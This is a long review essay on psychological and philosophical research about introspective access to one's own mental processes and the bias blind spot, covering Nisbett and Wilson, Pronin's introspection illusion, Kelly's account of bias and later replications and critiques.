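Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged weaknesses in their evidence. They had picked situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so the failure rate doesn't measure how often people are wrong in everyday life. They add that they were bad at picking such situations, and that most of the stimuli they expected to influence people had no effect. They accepted that some shoppers might have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. A student who gave some other reason for a choice may also have been right that it mattered more.

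Much of the evidence was also unpublished at the time. The job application study was still a manuscript, and appeared in a journal later in 1977. Nisbett and Wilson also argued that people in earlier experiments had not understood their own behaviour. Their evidence came from interviews left out of the original articles, and from letters in which the psychologists Elliot Aronson and Philip Zimbardo recalled what their participants used to say. In one of these experiments, people who took a dummy pill after being told it would cause palpitations tolerated an electric shock four times as strong as the shock tolerated by people who had not been told this. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. But the others' denials contradict only the researchers' theory of how the pill worked, which could be wrong. Nisbett and Wilson replied that something about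 the pill instructions must have made the difference, whatever the mechanism, and that the participants didn't mention the instructions.

In a 1978 reply, Smith and Miller argued that Nisbett and Wilson had stated their position so that no evidence could refute it. On that position, people who explain themselves wrongly lack access to their mental processes, and people who explain themselves correctly have used a causal theory that happens to be true. Nisbett and Wilson also hadn't defined the processes that people supposedly can't report. The complaint has some force, but the comparison with observers could refute the claim, because people might turn out to know more about themselves than observers do.

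Smith and Miller reanalysed the job application study with what they considered the proper statistical tests and found clear evidence that readers had access to what had influenced them. The correlations in the table compare group averages, only five at a time, one for each factor. Averages can hide self-knowledge. If attractiveness made some readers like the applicant more and others less, and each reader knew which way it had affected her, the average report and the average effect could both be close to zero.

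*Subjects' access to cognitive processes (1981)* adds that participants often say what they think an experimenter expects, and concludes that Nisbett and Wilson's data do not hold up once this is taken into account. This objection could easily apply to the noisy film, where the experimenter apologised for the disturbance and then asked whether it had affected the ratings. It seems less likely to apply to the stockings, where the interviewer's question about position invited people to say yes.

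Ericsson and Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, offered the most constructive criticism by explaining when reports should be accurate. They argued that people can report information they have attended to if they are asked about it soon enough. In one set of experiments they reviewed, people stated the rule they were following as they sorted cards, and they placed the card as stated on all but 11 of 34,408 trials. People who are asked about something they never attended to have to work out an answer, and may get it wrong.

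Ericsson and Simon thought that most of Nisbett and Wilson's questions could not be answered from memory. To answer "Why did you take more shock than average?", participants would have to compare themselves with people they had never met. They could not remember such a comparison, because it was never part of their thinking. Asking readers how a story would have affected them without a certain paragraph has the same problem. On this view, the questions are at fault, and people's memories of their own thinking may be good.

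This is right about the experiments, but it also applies to the questions that matter outside the laboratory. Answering "Did the accent affect your decision?" requires the same kind of comparison, which the interviewer can't avoid by recalling her thoughts more carefully. Ericsson and Simon's account also doesn't explain why the shoppers said that position had not affected them, since people who cannot remember whether it did ought to say that they don't know.

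According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence that people know themselves only in the way they know others is still contentious. The encyclopedia cites, among other sources, a review that the psychologist Peter White wrote a decade after Nisbett and Wilson's article. It also notes that no major defender of the view applies it to everything in the mind.

Newell and Shanks made a broader criticism in *Unconscious influences on decision making* (2014). By then many psychologists believed in an intelligent unconscious that weighs evidence and makes decisions by itself. Newell and Shanks argued that researchers had often tested for awareness badly, for instance by asking too late or too vaguely, and had accepted striking results without looking for more ordinary explanations. In *The Primacy of Conscious Decision Making*, a reply to commentators, they described their target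 as the common belief that unconscious influences often bias decisions.

Failed replications have since strengthened their case. In a famous 1996 experiment by John Bargh and colleagues, students rearranged scrambled sentences, and those given words associated with old age afterwards walked more slowly down the corridor. Stéphane Doyen and colleagues repeated this in 2012, timing the walk with infrared sensors, and found no difference. In a second experiment, they found a difference only when the experimenters expected one. In 2018, a joint project reported results from 23 laboratories on another well-known claim, that thinking about professors makes people better at general knowledge questions, and found essentially no effect.

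Anyone who believed in non-conscious influence because of experiments like these should believe in it less. But the experiments concern whether slight cues can steer complicated behaviour at all, and if the cues have no effect, the experiments can't show whether people would detect one. The evidence for other influences has held up well. Anchoring is among the most reliably replicated findings in psychology, and explaining it doesn't require a sophisticated unconscious. A person sees a high number, knows that she has seen it, and gives a higher answer than she otherwise would.

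### When introspection works

Adam Hahn and colleagues (2014) asked participants to predict their own results on implicit association tests for five social groups before taking them. The test measures how much faster someone sorts words and pictures when a social group shares a response key with good words than when it shares one with bad words. Psychologists had often treated the result as a measure of attitudes hidden from the person who holds them, partly because it agrees poorly with the opinions people report. Yet the participants' predictions were surprisingly accurate, and more so than one would expect if they had merely guessed how most participants respond. So people can apparently sense a quick reaction that they would not endorse as their opinion. The study did not test whether they can tell how that reaction affects a later decision.

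The best recent evidence on decisions themselves comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. They asked people to make 100 choices, each between two rental homes described by nine features such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. The features varied between choices, so the researchers could estimate from each person's choices how much weight they gave each feature. For example, someone who takes the larger home almost every time, whatever the traffic, gives size a large weight. Afterwards, participants said how much they thought each feature had counted.

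For the average participant, reported and estimated weights correlated 0.80 in one version of the experiment and 0.86 in another. The correlation was 0.57 in a version with real films. About half the people choosing homes had relied on a single feature, which is easy to report, but the correlations were 0.75 and 0.82 when these people were excluded. Before seeing the results, 147 decision scientists and others in the field had predicted, on average, a correlation of 0.44 for the homes. Only three predicted 0.80 or higher.

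Morris and colleagues then applied Nisbett and Wilson's own test. They recruited new people as observers, showed each one all of an earlier participant's choices, and paid them according to how well they worked out that participant's weights. The observers did fairly well, with correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films, but the original participants did better (0.80 and 0.57) without being paid for accuracy. The original participants must have known something that was not visible in their choices. Researchers have since used much the same design to test AI models.

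This extra knowledge may not have come from introspection. Someone who has always hated small homes could report giving size a large weight without observing anything about her latest choices. Participants with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate, so Morris and colleagues think this is unlikely to be the whole explanation, but they do not rule it out.

The conditions also favoured accurate reports. Participants saw the features in a table, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew from the start that they should pay attention to how they were choosing. The study did not manipulate anything that they would have been surprised or embarrassed to be swayed by. Morris and colleagues propose adding subtle visual cues known to shift such choices, to see whether people can report those too. Until someone does that, their results are compatible with Nisbett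 and Wilson's, because Morris and colleagues asked about features that people were deliberately comparing, while Nisbett and Wilson mostly studied things that nobody would think to compare.

Not every study of this kind has found such accuracy. In a student thesis, Farber (2026) had 471 people make 27 choices between foods that differed in nine ways and then rank the nine features by importance. Only 12.9% ranked first the feature that seemed to matter most in their choices, compared with about 11% expected by chance. People may know less about how they choose food than about how they choose homes. But 27 choices are few for estimating how much each of nine features mattered. Morris and colleagues used 100 because their simulations showed they needed a large number. Some of Farber's participants may therefore have been right about themselves and the estimates wrong.

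### Which influences people can report

People can usually report a consideration that they attended to and used as a reason, especially soon afterwards. They are also likely to be right about what shaped a judgement when they have learned explicit rules for making it, as mechanics and admissions officers have, though an observer who knows the rules can do as well. And they can name an obvious cause of an obvious reaction, as when someone dislikes a stranger who has just hit her.

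People do much worse with what Nisbett and Wilson call the mechanics of judgement, such as order, position, contrast with whatever came just before, and anchors. Nobody thinks a pair of stockings is better for being on the right-hand side of a table, so people don't consider position when choosing or think of it when they look back. Nisbett and Wilson expected people also to overlook tone of voice and posture, for which they have few words, and things that fail to happen, as when someone seems unfriendly because he never smiled. They expected the same of small causes with large effects. Insomniacs in one of Nisbett's studies blamed stress or neurosis for their bad nights and ignored overheated bedrooms and irregular hours. These further cases are mostly reasoned predictions, with much less evidence behind them than the effects of anchors and order.

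The same factor can be easy to report in one decision and impossible to report in another. If the interviewer marks a candidate down for a foreign accent because she thinks the job requires a local one, she can say so afterwards. But suppose the accent makes his answer about budgets sound vaguer to her than it was. She remembers marking him down for vagueness and reports it accurately, but wrongly denies that the accent affected her. Going over her reasons again won't correct the mistake, because the vagueness she heard is one of those reasons.

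## How people weigh their own thoughts against their own behaviour

The interviewer found no prejudice in her thoughts and concluded that she had been fair, because she assumed she would have noticed a prejudice strong enough to change her verdict. Her colleague cannot examine her thoughts, so he starts from what she did. She gave a low mark to the only candidate with a foreign accent, and he believes that people often mark such candidates down without meaning to. When she tells him that she felt no dislike, he thinks a prejudiced interviewer might say the same, and he concludes that the accent probably did affect her. Yet he judged his own vote by examining his own thoughts, just as she did.

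In *The Introspection Illusion*, Pronin (2009) divides this pattern into four parts. First, the interviewer gives heavy weight to her own thoughts and feelings when she judges herself, and second, she doesn't give such weight to her colleague's when she judges him. Third, she pays little attention to her own conduct, such as the marks she gave, although she would look at his. Fourth, she would value her own introspections above his even if she knew everything he had been thinking. Without this last part, her inability to read his mind could explain the whole difference.

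Pronin traces the pattern to people feeling that they directly perceive their own thoughts and other people's actions. For example, a person may find in her own thoughts a sincere intention to be fair, or no wish to be unfair, and take either as proof that she was fair.

### Feelings as signs of bias

If people judge their own bias by introspection, they should admit to the biases they can feel. In a survey that Pronin describes, travellers at San Francisco airport compared themselves with other people travelling that day. They rated themselves as less prone to most biases, but the gap disappeared for biases that people tend to notice in themselves. One of these was comparing oneself in hard times with people who are worse off, often with a nagging awareness of doing so. The 2002 result for procrastination and missed deadlines was similar, though larger replications only partly confirmed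 it.

Pronin and her colleagues also tried to change how people interpreted their feelings. Students at a selective American university read that the university might limit the number of students from the Northeast by deducting 20% from the score of every applicant who went to school there. The students said whether they supported the policy and how biased they felt in judging it. The description was on purple paper, and the experimenter told some students that the colour had annoyed earlier participants and might put them in a bad mood.

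A remark about the paper let some students blame it for any annoyance they felt. Northeastern students who received the remark rated themselves as less biased than Northeasterners who did not. The remark made no difference to the ratings of students from elsewhere, who had felt little annoyance. Northeasterners apparently treated their annoyance as a sign of bias unless they had another explanation for it. The result only just reached statistical significance, but the experiment is valuable because it did not rely on students to say what evidence they had used.

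It also illustrates how someone can notice a relevant feeling and still explain it away. Whether the annoyed students were biased is less clear, because 91% of all the students opposed the policy, and those from the Northeast were no more likely to oppose it than the rest.

Introspection could also explain why people admit to bias in general more readily than in a judgement they have just made. They can search the thoughts behind a recent judgement, but have no such thoughts to search when they consider their judgements in general. In *Peering Into the Bias Blind Spot*, Ehrlinger, Gilovich and Ross (2005) tested this with 99 students at Cornell University. Some predicted how likely they were, compared with other students, to experience six events, such as owning a home or getting lung cancer. Others each looked at the predictions of one of those students. The rest only imagined the predictions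 that they, or the average student, would make. Everyone then marked on a line how far the predictions reflected honesty or wishful thinking.

Students thought that the predictions they had just made were the least biased. A second experiment, in which 127 students judged ratings of traits such as intelligence and likability, gave the same pattern. But in the first experiment, students also saw less bias in another student's actual predictions than in those they imagined an average student making. They could not have introspected on either, so something else must make actual predictions look less biased than imagined ones. Perhaps actual predictions are less boastful than people expect. That effect and the usual tendency to see less bias in oneself than in others could together explain why students rated their own actual predictions the least biased.

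### Overlooking one's own conduct

In *Valuing thoughts, ignoring behavior*, Pronin and Kugler (2007) examined whether people consider their own behaviour when they judge their own bias. They reused the supposed test of social intelligence from the 2002 research, but this time the experimenter told every test-taker that they had done badly. Each test-taker talked into a tape recorder about whether the test was valid, rated its validity, and judged how far the low score had biased that rating. Observers saw the score and the rating, and also judged how far the score had biased the test-taker's rating.

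Test-takers saw less bias in themselves than observers saw in them. In Pronin's account of the results, the more harshly someone had rated the test, the more bias observers saw in the rating (a correlation of 0.48). Test-takers' judgements of their own bias were only weakly related to how harshly they had rated the test (0.17, which could be chance). In another experiment, people rated their own traits against the average. Observers saw more bias in those who rated themselves further above average (0.34), but the self-raters' judgements of their own bias were barely related to their ratings (0.09).

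These correlations are based on recordings from only 27 test-takers. With that many people, a correlation of 0.17 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.5, so test-takers may have taken nearly as much notice of their own harshness as observers did.

Ehrlinger and colleagues got similar results in both of their experiments. They measured how far each student's predictions or trait ratings departed from what other students expected. A large departure can suggest bias; a student who claims to be much less likely than her classmates to get cancer, for example, may be engaging in wishful thinking. Other students saw more bias in people whose answers departed further from expectations (correlations of 0.45 and 0.39), but students' judgements of their own bias were almost unrelated to how unusual their answers were (−0.01 and 0.09). Chance could explain any one of these four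 contrasts between self and other, but it less plausibly explains all four.

These results don't prove that the observers were right. A test-taker who spotted real flaws in the test had good reason to rate it harshly, and because every test-taker had "failed", the researchers could not tell how she would have rated it after passing.

Predictions about finishing work are a better test because they can be checked against the actual completion date. Pronin describes a 1994 study by Roger Buehler and colleagues in which students predicted when they would complete projects such as an honours thesis. The students focused on their intention to work hard and were too optimistic. They predicted other students' progress more accurately, and their predictions about themselves were more accurate when the researchers told them to think about how similar projects had gone before.

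### Following the crowd

Conformity is a useful test of the theory because people often copy others without noticing, while the copying is easy for observers to see, as when two neighbours buy the same car. In *Alone in a Crowd of Sheep*, Pronin, Berger and Molouki (2007) first asked 44 Princeton students how much 16 kinds of social influence affected them, such as crossing their legs when a conversation partner does, picking up moral values from celebrities, and drinking because their friends drink. On a scale where 4 meant "as much as the average Princeton student" and 7 meant much more, the students' average rating for themselves was 3.69.

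Four psychology students independently rated each influence from 1 to 5 for how desirable it was and for how likely people were to be aware of it and go along with it on purpose. The researchers then calculated how each participant's answers varied with these two ratings. On average, participants rated their own susceptibility 0.22 points lower for each one-point drop in desirability and 0.21 points lower for each one-point drop in consciousness. Each effect held after allowing for the other, so vanity and how easy an influence is to notice both seem to matter. However, the statistical evidence for both effects was only moderate. The consciousness rating also combined awareness with intention, so people may have admitted to following others when they had chosen to, rather than when they could feel it happening.

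Next, the researchers tried to remove the stigma of conforming. They found 40 Princeton students who owned an iPod, then a fashionable music player. Half read that being influenced by friends' purchases is good because shared experiences bring people together, and half read that it is bad because it stops people thinking for themselves. Both groups thought that social influence had affected their own purchase less than the average student's, with averages of 3.50 and 3.10 on a scale where 5 meant "the same".

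The difference between the two groups could easily be due to chance, but that is weak evidence that stigma doesn't matter. Each group had only about 20 students, and even those who read the favourable version rated the desirability of being influenced at 5.65 out of 9, barely above neutral.

*Do People Really Think They are Alone in a Crowd of Sheep?* (Plowman, 2020), an honours thesis at Appalachian State University, repeated this experiment with 287 students, using iPhones. Students again thought they had conformed less than average, but the gap was 0.39 standard deviations, compared with about 1 in the original. Reading that conforming was good or bad had little effect on how desirable students thought it was, so the thesis does not settle the question of stigma either.

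People might think that any individual, not only themselves, conforms less than a crowd. In earlier research, people who compared one randomly chosen soap with a group of pleasant soaps tended to rate the single soap as better, whichever one it was. To rule out this explanation, Plowman asked some students about a close friend who owned an iPhone, and they rated the friend almost exactly at the average (4.01, where 4 meant "the same"). The gap therefore seems to be specific to oneself, which is consistent with both the introspection illusion and vanity.

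In their third study, Pronin, Berger and Molouki controlled the influence. They showed 44 Princeton students 18 proposals about university life, each with a note saying whether a panel of fellow undergraduates supported it. The researchers had invented the panel's positions and assigned them at random. A student who ignored the panel would be expected to agree with it on about 9 proposals, but the average was 10.55. This is the result one would expect if the panel decided about three of each student's votes and had no effect on the other fifteen:

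3.1 + (14.9 ÷ 2) = 10.55.

Students then saw their own votes next to the panel's, followed by the votes of another supposed participant. The researchers had made up this second record by rearranging the student's own votes so that it agreed with the panel just as often. Students still thought the panel had less influence on them than on the other person (3.07 against 3.61 out of 7). They also thought the contents of the proposals had more influence on them than on the other person.

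The students as a group had no reason to expect a typical participant to be more easily influenced than they were. Any one student could still have been right, since she knew why she had voted as she did but had only a list of the other person's votes. The students also misremembered the records, recalling on average that they had agreed with the panel 9.91 times and that the other person had done so 10.98 times.

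### Hearing what someone else was thinking

Jones and Nisbett suggested that people judge themselves and others differently partly because they have different information about each. If this were the only reason, observers who heard a person's thoughts should judge her more as she judges herself. Pronin and Kugler tested this by playing the test-takers' recordings to half of the observers. According to Pronin, these observers saw as much bias as those who had not heard the recordings. Hearing the raters' spoken thoughts did not change observers' judgments in the trait-rating experiment either.

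In the recordings, only 3 of the 27 test-takers and 1 of the 32 people who rated their traits showed any awareness that they might be biased. Most of a new group of observers thought the recordings were genuine, which suggests that the original observers did not suspect the speakers of hiding something. Ignoring a sincere denial can be reasonable when the influence would have left no trace in the person's thoughts.

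Pronin, Berger and Molouki gave observers more informative thoughts in their fourth study. They asked 32 Stanford students to write down all their thoughts as they read three proposals for California, such as letting larger cargoes into the port of Los Angeles. Each description said which party supported the proposal and which opposed it. The students voted and said how much their party's views had influenced them. Another 32 students each read one voter's thoughts, votes and party affiliation, and judged how much the party's views had influenced that voter.

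Voters rated their party's influence on them at 3.97 out of 7, while observers rated it at 4.84. Some voters had written remarks such as "The Democrats are usually right". Those who wrote more of these remarks reported more influence (a correlation of 0.58), but observers gave the remarks almost no weight (0.06). The difference between these correlations is unlikely to be due to chance.

In this experiment, the observers may have been the ones who overlooked useful evidence. A voter who remembers thinking that her party is usually right has a good reason to suspect the party swayed her. Morris and colleagues likewise found that people knew more about how they had chosen homes and films than observers could work out from their choices. The introspection illusion therefore doesn't mean one should always prefer an observer's verdict, because people can give too little weight to other people's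 thoughts as well as too much to their own.

It is also uncertain how much the party really influenced the voters. On average, they sided with it on 2.38 of the 3 proposals, compared with the 1.5 that the researchers expected by chance. But the paper describes only one pairing of proposals with parties, so if most voters were Democrats who liked the two proposals labelled Democratic, they would have sided with their party anyway. Students in pilot testing had guessed that Democrats and Republicans would be about equally likely to support each proposal, but their guesses don't rule out this explanation.

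Pronin, Berger and Molouki also cite a 2003 study in which Geoffrey Cohen found that the position people believed their party had taken strongly affected their support for various domestic policies. Participants denied that their party's position had influenced them, but recognised that it would influence the average Democrat or Republican.

### Different definitions for oneself and for others

People may also mean something different by "bias" when they judge themselves than when they judge others. Pronin and Kugler asked students what it would mean to be biased in situations such as playing roulette after the ball has landed on red four times in a row. Students could choose a thought, that black must be due, or an action, placing an unusually large bet on black. Pronin reports that 68% of students who imagined themselves at the table chose the thought, compared with 42% of those who imagined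 someone called Linda.

Students gave similar answers about how another person should judge them. They said that someone who wanted to know whether they were prone to self-serving bias would learn more from their thoughts than from their behaviour, but that behaviour would be more informative than thoughts in judging a fellow student.

In their last study, Pronin, Berger and Molouki asked 92 Stanford students what counts as conforming in three situations. In one, most people at a restaurant table order the Caesar salad, and students could define conforming either as considering whether to order it too or as ordering it. Across the three situations, they chose the definition based on thoughts 63% of the time for themselves and 38% of the time for others.

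The researchers consider the behavioural definition better because dictionaries define conformity as a kind of behaviour. But a person who fits either definition might have ordered the same thing anyway, in which case the others did not influence her. The answers still show that students applied different standards to themselves and to others, although neither standard was adequate.

People sometimes know what they would otherwise have done. Ehrlinger and colleagues give the example of someone who loses a coin toss and proposes best of three, fully aware that he would not have suggested it if he had won.

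### Experience as insight or as bias

Introspection can also persuade people that a possible source of bias has made them wiser. A politician whose daughter has diabetes may say that her illness helps him understand the need for medical research, while his opponents say he can't judge the matter fairly because of it. He remembers what he learned from her illness, but doesn't remember it distorting his view of the evidence. Ehrlinger and colleagues accept that such experience can be informative, but point out that it also gives people a stake in the outcome.

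In one of their studies, the researchers asked 75 athletes to imagine a student committee discussing whether to open a new weight room to intramural athletes, who compete only within the university. Only varsity athletes, who represent Cornell against other universities, could use the room. The athletes marked on a 16 cm line whether a committee member's athletic status would make it harder or easier for that member to see the issue clearly. Varsity athletes placed a fellow varsity athlete 2.41 cm towards "easier" and an intramural athlete 4.22 cm towards "harder". Intramural athletes made the opposite judgements, at 0.90 cm and 2.14 cm. White and minority students disagreed in the same way about whose ethnicity would help them to judge a change in admissions policy.

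These students were judging other people, whose thoughts they could not observe. Ehrlinger and colleagues suggest that the students used their own experience to infer that of someone in the same position. They may also have expected the fellow athlete to agree with them, and so to seem right.

The researchers studied how 68 people at campus events about the Middle East conflict judged the effect of their own background. Arab and Muslim participants thought theirs gave them more insight than bias. Jewish participants thought theirs gave them not much of either. Both groups thought the other side's background was more of a handicap than their own.

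### Asking people how they judged

Many of these studies ask people what evidence they used, although much of the theory rests on findings that people often explain their own judgements badly. In a study of trait ratings, Ehrlinger and colleagues asked students how much they had tried to get inside their own head, or the average student's, to look for self-serving motives. Students judging themselves said they had done this more than those judging others did (5.38 against 4.39 out of 9), and said they had relied less on general ideas about how people behave (4.60 against 5.74). The students may have been reporting what they did, or what they thought a person would naturally do.

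The measure was also weak because it used a single question about introspection. Ehrlinger and colleagues dropped two other questions because it wasn't clear that those measured introspection, though including them gave the same results. Students who said they had relied more on general ideas than on introspection saw only slightly more bias (a correlation of 0.22, which could be due to chance). Mandel and colleagues later found an even weaker relationship in a much larger sample.

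Pronin, Berger and Molouki obtained stronger results in their studies of the panel and the voters. When they adjusted statistically for the evidence people said they had used, the gap between ratings of influence on oneself and on others was no longer distinguishable from zero. But people rated the influence before saying how they had judged it, so they may have been justifying ratings they had already given. In the study of voters, when the researchers adjusted for the ratings of influence instead, the difference in the evidence people said they had used could also have been due to chance.

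The researchers checked some of these reports. In the panel study, students who said they had paid more attention to votes gave ratings of influence that followed the votes more closely. In a further study, 101 people described an occasion when they or a peer had definitely conformed, and explained how they knew. Even though they had already acknowledged the conformity, they still cited thoughts more for themselves and behaviour more for others.

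Direct questions about bias may also put people on the defensive. To avoid this, *Bias in bias recognition* (2020) had people predict how they or someone else would think, feel and act in situations where prior beliefs or social stigma could affect them. People still expected these to affect others but not themselves.

The best test of whether relying on introspection causes the gap is to change that reliance and see whether the gap changes. Pronin and Kugler tried this by teaching students how little introspection can reveal before asking them to compare themselves with their classmates.

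## Other explanations of the blind spot

People could rate themselves as less biased than others for reasons that don't involve introspection. They might find the belief pleasant, see other people's disagreement as bias, or repeat what the questionnaire has just told them about people in general. These explanations could all be true at once, along with the introspection illusion, but they lead to different predictions about when the gap should grow, shrink or disappear.

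### Thinking well of oneself

If the blind spot comes from self-enhancement, the motive to see oneself in a favourable light, people should deny most firmly the biases they would be most ashamed of, however easy those are to notice. If it comes from a failure to notice one's own biases, it should be largest for biases that are hard to notice, whether or not they are shameful.

Pronin and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in the last of the three surveys in their 2002 paper, held at San Francisco airport. They added seven biases to those in the earlier surveys, including trusting strangers too much and overrating one's friends. Each of the 76 travellers read descriptions of roughly half of the 18 biases and failings, judged how common each was among that day's travellers, and compared themselves with the average traveller on a scale from 1 (much less susceptible) through 5 (the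 same) to 9 (much more susceptible).

Six psychology students separately rated how aware people eventually become of showing each bias, and how badly it reflects on them. The researchers left out procrastination and fear of public speaking, which are not biases, and split the other 16 items in half twice, once by each rating.

| Group of biases | Points below the average traveller |
|---|---|
| Hard to notice | 0.53 |
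| Easy to notice | 0.04 |
| Undesirable | 0.61 |
| Less undesirable | −0.05 |

Both expectations held because the two divisions produced nearly the same halves. Biases that were hard to notice also tended to be undesirable (a correlation of 0.49), and only two or three of the 16 did not fit this pattern. One was the gambler's fallacy (for example, thinking that black is due after a run of red), which the raters considered embarrassing but easy to notice.

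The correlations favour self-enhancement. Travellers' tendency to exempt themselves from a bias correlated more strongly with how undesirable the bias was (0.70) than with how hard it was to notice (0.42, which could be chance). A standard adjustment for the overlap between these two features leaves correlations of about 0.6 for undesirability and 0.1 for being hard to notice. With 16 biases these figures are very rough, and Pronin and colleagues gave up trying to separate the two features statistically because so few biases had one without the other. The later study of conformity among Princeton students found separate effects of about equal size.

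Pronin and colleagues argued that the biases people consider shameful will mostly be ones they haven't noticed in themselves. They reasoned that someone who notices a shameful bias in herself will try to get rid of it. If she fails, she is likely to decide that everyone has it and that it isn't so shameful after all.

Pronin and colleagues also point out that people do not always flatter themselves. They tend to rate themselves below average at telling jokes and programming computers, where a lack of skill is hard to miss. Scopelliti and colleagues found that blind spot scores had little connection with self-esteem and none with narcissism. However, if nearly everyone wants to think well of themselves, that motive could produce a gap in nearly everyone without explaining why it is larger in some people.

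### Disagreement as a sign of bias

Another explanation is naive realism: people who think they see things as they are will look for something wrong with anyone who disagrees. Pronin, Gilovich and Ross think people are especially likely to find bias when the disagreement is about politics. People infer little from a disagreement about where to set the thermostat, but they can attribute a political opponent's views to many distorting influences, such as self-interest, pressure from friends and the media.

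If this explanation is right, people should see more bias in those who disagree with them more. Partisans in the 1995 study did see more ideological influence on their opponents than on their allies. In Northern Ireland, Pronin and colleagues were finding that Nationalists and Unionists each thought the other side was more likely to put emotion before reason and to distort the past.

These comparisons can't isolate the effect of disagreement, since political opponents often dislike each other for other reasons. Naive realism also doesn't easily explain why the partisans thought ideology had influenced even their allies more than themselves. Perhaps the partisans thought their allies held more extreme views than their own. Introspection is a simpler explanation, because each partisan could recall her own reasons but not her allies'.

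Naive realism also has difficulty explaining the airport travellers' answers. They knew nothing about the opinions of the strangers around them, so no particular disagreement could have made those strangers look biased. The travellers may have been drawing on a lifetime of arguments with other people. Naive realism does explain why people admit to the planning fallacy, since a missed deadline shows that their prediction was wrong.

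### Whether opponents must seem biased

The Princeton philosopher Thomas Kelly argues that seeing bias in one's opponents is often rational. In *Bias*, Kelly (2022) defines a bias roughly as a systematic departure from a genuine norm or standard of correctness. An archer whose arrows keep landing low and to the left resembles a biased person, while one whose arrows land all around the target is merely unskilled. The standard can be something other than accuracy, such as a moral norm. A man who is rude to everyone breaks a moral norm without being biased, but he is biased if he is ruder to women than to men.

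Suppose the interviewer and her colleague go on to mark 40 candidates. He gives those with foreign accents about two points more than she does, and they agree about everyone else. If she believes her marks are right, she must conclude that his are systematically too high for that group, and so that he is biased in its favour, even if she knows nothing about how he arrived at them. If he believes his own marks are right, he must likewise conclude that she is biased against the group.

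Kelly calls this the perspectival character of bias attributions, meaning that a person's views on a subject limit whom she can consistently regard as biased about it. He uses it to explain why people so often answer an accusation of bias with one of their own. The argument doesn't cover every disagreement. If the two sets of marks had differed at random, the interviewer would have had to conclude only that her colleague had made mistakes.

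The same reasoning applies to her view of herself. To conclude that her marks are biased, she would have to think them systematically wrong, and then she would no longer believe in them. Kelly (2023), in *Bias, norms, introspection, and the bias blind spot*, infers that introspection must be an unreliable way to detect one's own biases, and that even God could not have made creatures for whom it was reliable. Psychologists treat naive realism as an assumption people make about their own objectivity, but on Kelly's argument the blind spot follows from simply having opinions.

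A review in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* questions whether systematic error is enough to show bias. It describes a basketball referee who always penalises the attacker for collisions that were the defender's fault, whichever team is attacking. His errors are systematic, but he seems incompetent rather than biased. People who once concluded from the available evidence that the sun goes round the earth were not biased either. If the reviewer is right, the interviewer may conclude only that her colleague keeps making the same mistake, perhaps because someone gave him misleading information.

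Kelly anticipates such cases, for example a person who always makes the same mistake in long division. He answers that he is sharpening a useful concept and does not need to match every ordinary use of the word. His argument is most convincing when the supposed errors all favour one group or one side, as the colleague's marks do.

Whether the interviewer can establish bias from her colleague's marks alone depends on how bias is defined. In their introduction to *Reason, Bias, and Inquiry* (2022), Ballantyne and Dunning write that psychologists usually define bias by outcome, while a chapter by Kelly and Sarah McGrath treats the process behind a judgement as more basic. If bias lies in the process, the interviewer would also need to know how her colleague reached his marks, or at least have reason to think that only a faulty process would produce such marks.

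The reviewer also asks whether people who disagree should remain so confident. The colleague has as much reason to accuse the interviewer as she has to accuse him, so perhaps both should become less sure. If she came to think his marks were as likely to be right as hers, she would no longer be committed to calling him biased. Kelly's argument shows what follows from her belief in her marks, but not that she should keep that belief.

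Kelly replies that someone who is in fact unbiased will generally be in a stronger position to hold her ground. He defends this claim again in *Bias Defended*, where he answers the philosopher Jonathan Matheson. The reviewer thinks Kelly confuses being reliable with being rational. A man with an inborn sense of north, but no evidence that he has one, may point the right way every time, yet from his own point of view he is still guessing. Even if Kelly is right, the interviewer can't use his reply to find out whether she is the unbiased one.

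Kelly's *In Defense of Bias* (2025), a reply to three other critics, grants that the credibility of his claims depends in some ways on further empirical research. One question is how often people detect a bias by its symptoms. The interviewer could notice that the accent irritated her and take this as a warning before deciding that any of her marks was wrong. The Northeastern students who judged the admissions policy seem to have treated their annoyance as such a warning.

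### Repeating what the questionnaire says

Mandel and colleagues blame much of the gap on the questionnaires and think participants may be drawing a reasonable inference. A participant who reads that people show a certain tendency assumes the researchers told her this because it is true and relevant. She gives the average respondent a high rating because the average respondent is one of those people. The statement doesn't settle whether she has the tendency herself, so she can give herself a lower rating without necessarily misjudging herself.

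In their first experiment, 653 Americans and Canadians each read seven of the 14 descriptions from Scopelliti and colleagues' scale. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated themselves 4.20 and the average survey respondent 4.73, a gap of 0.45 standard deviations. In the second experiment, 404 people rated six biases, including anchoring. They did other tasks between rating themselves and rating others, to make them less likely to compare their answers. The gap was 0.40 standard deviations (4.36 against 4.84), and the order of the ratings didn't matter.

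The researchers reasoned that if participants were repeating what they had read, most would rate others above the middle of the scale, and ratings of others would vary less than self-ratings. Both predictions were correct. In the first experiment, 74% of participants rated others above the midpoint on average, while 50% rated themselves above it. In the second, the figures were 78% and 62%. Self-ratings varied more than ratings of others for every bias.

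Neither result favours this explanation over the others. Anything that makes people rate others higher than themselves will tend to push more ratings of others above the midpoint. Self-ratings should also vary more than ratings of others, even if everyone answers with perfect accuracy, because people differ from one another but are all estimating the same average respondent.

The wording of the descriptions allows a more direct test of whether participants were repeating what they had read. In the first experiment, seven of the 14 descriptions said only that "some people" show the bias, while the other seven left out "some". If participants were repeating the descriptions, they should have rated others higher after the unqualified ones. They rated others slightly lower (4.70 against 4.78 on average), and the gap was about the same (0.55 against 0.49). The comparison is rough because the two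 sets covered different biases and readers may not have noticed the word "some".

In an earlier study, Scopelliti and colleagues used the same 14 descriptions and scale as Mandel and colleagues but found an average gap of 1.48 points, nearly three times as large. The wording can't explain this difference. Scopelliti and colleagues' participants compared themselves with the average American, while Mandel and colleagues' participants compared themselves with the average survey respondent, whom they may have thought of as more like themselves. The samples also differed.

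### Cases that test the wording explanation

Mandel and colleagues find support for their account in the first survey of 2002, in which students rated a parent much as they rated themselves. Someone who knows her mother well doesn't need to rely on a general statement about people to rate her. But self-enhancement could also explain this result if it extends to one's family. Mandel and colleagues cite a 1996 study by Klar and colleagues, which found that people were about as optimistic about events they can control for someone close to them as for themselves, and more optimistic for both than for the average peer. This optimism doesn't obviously depend on reading a statement about people in general.

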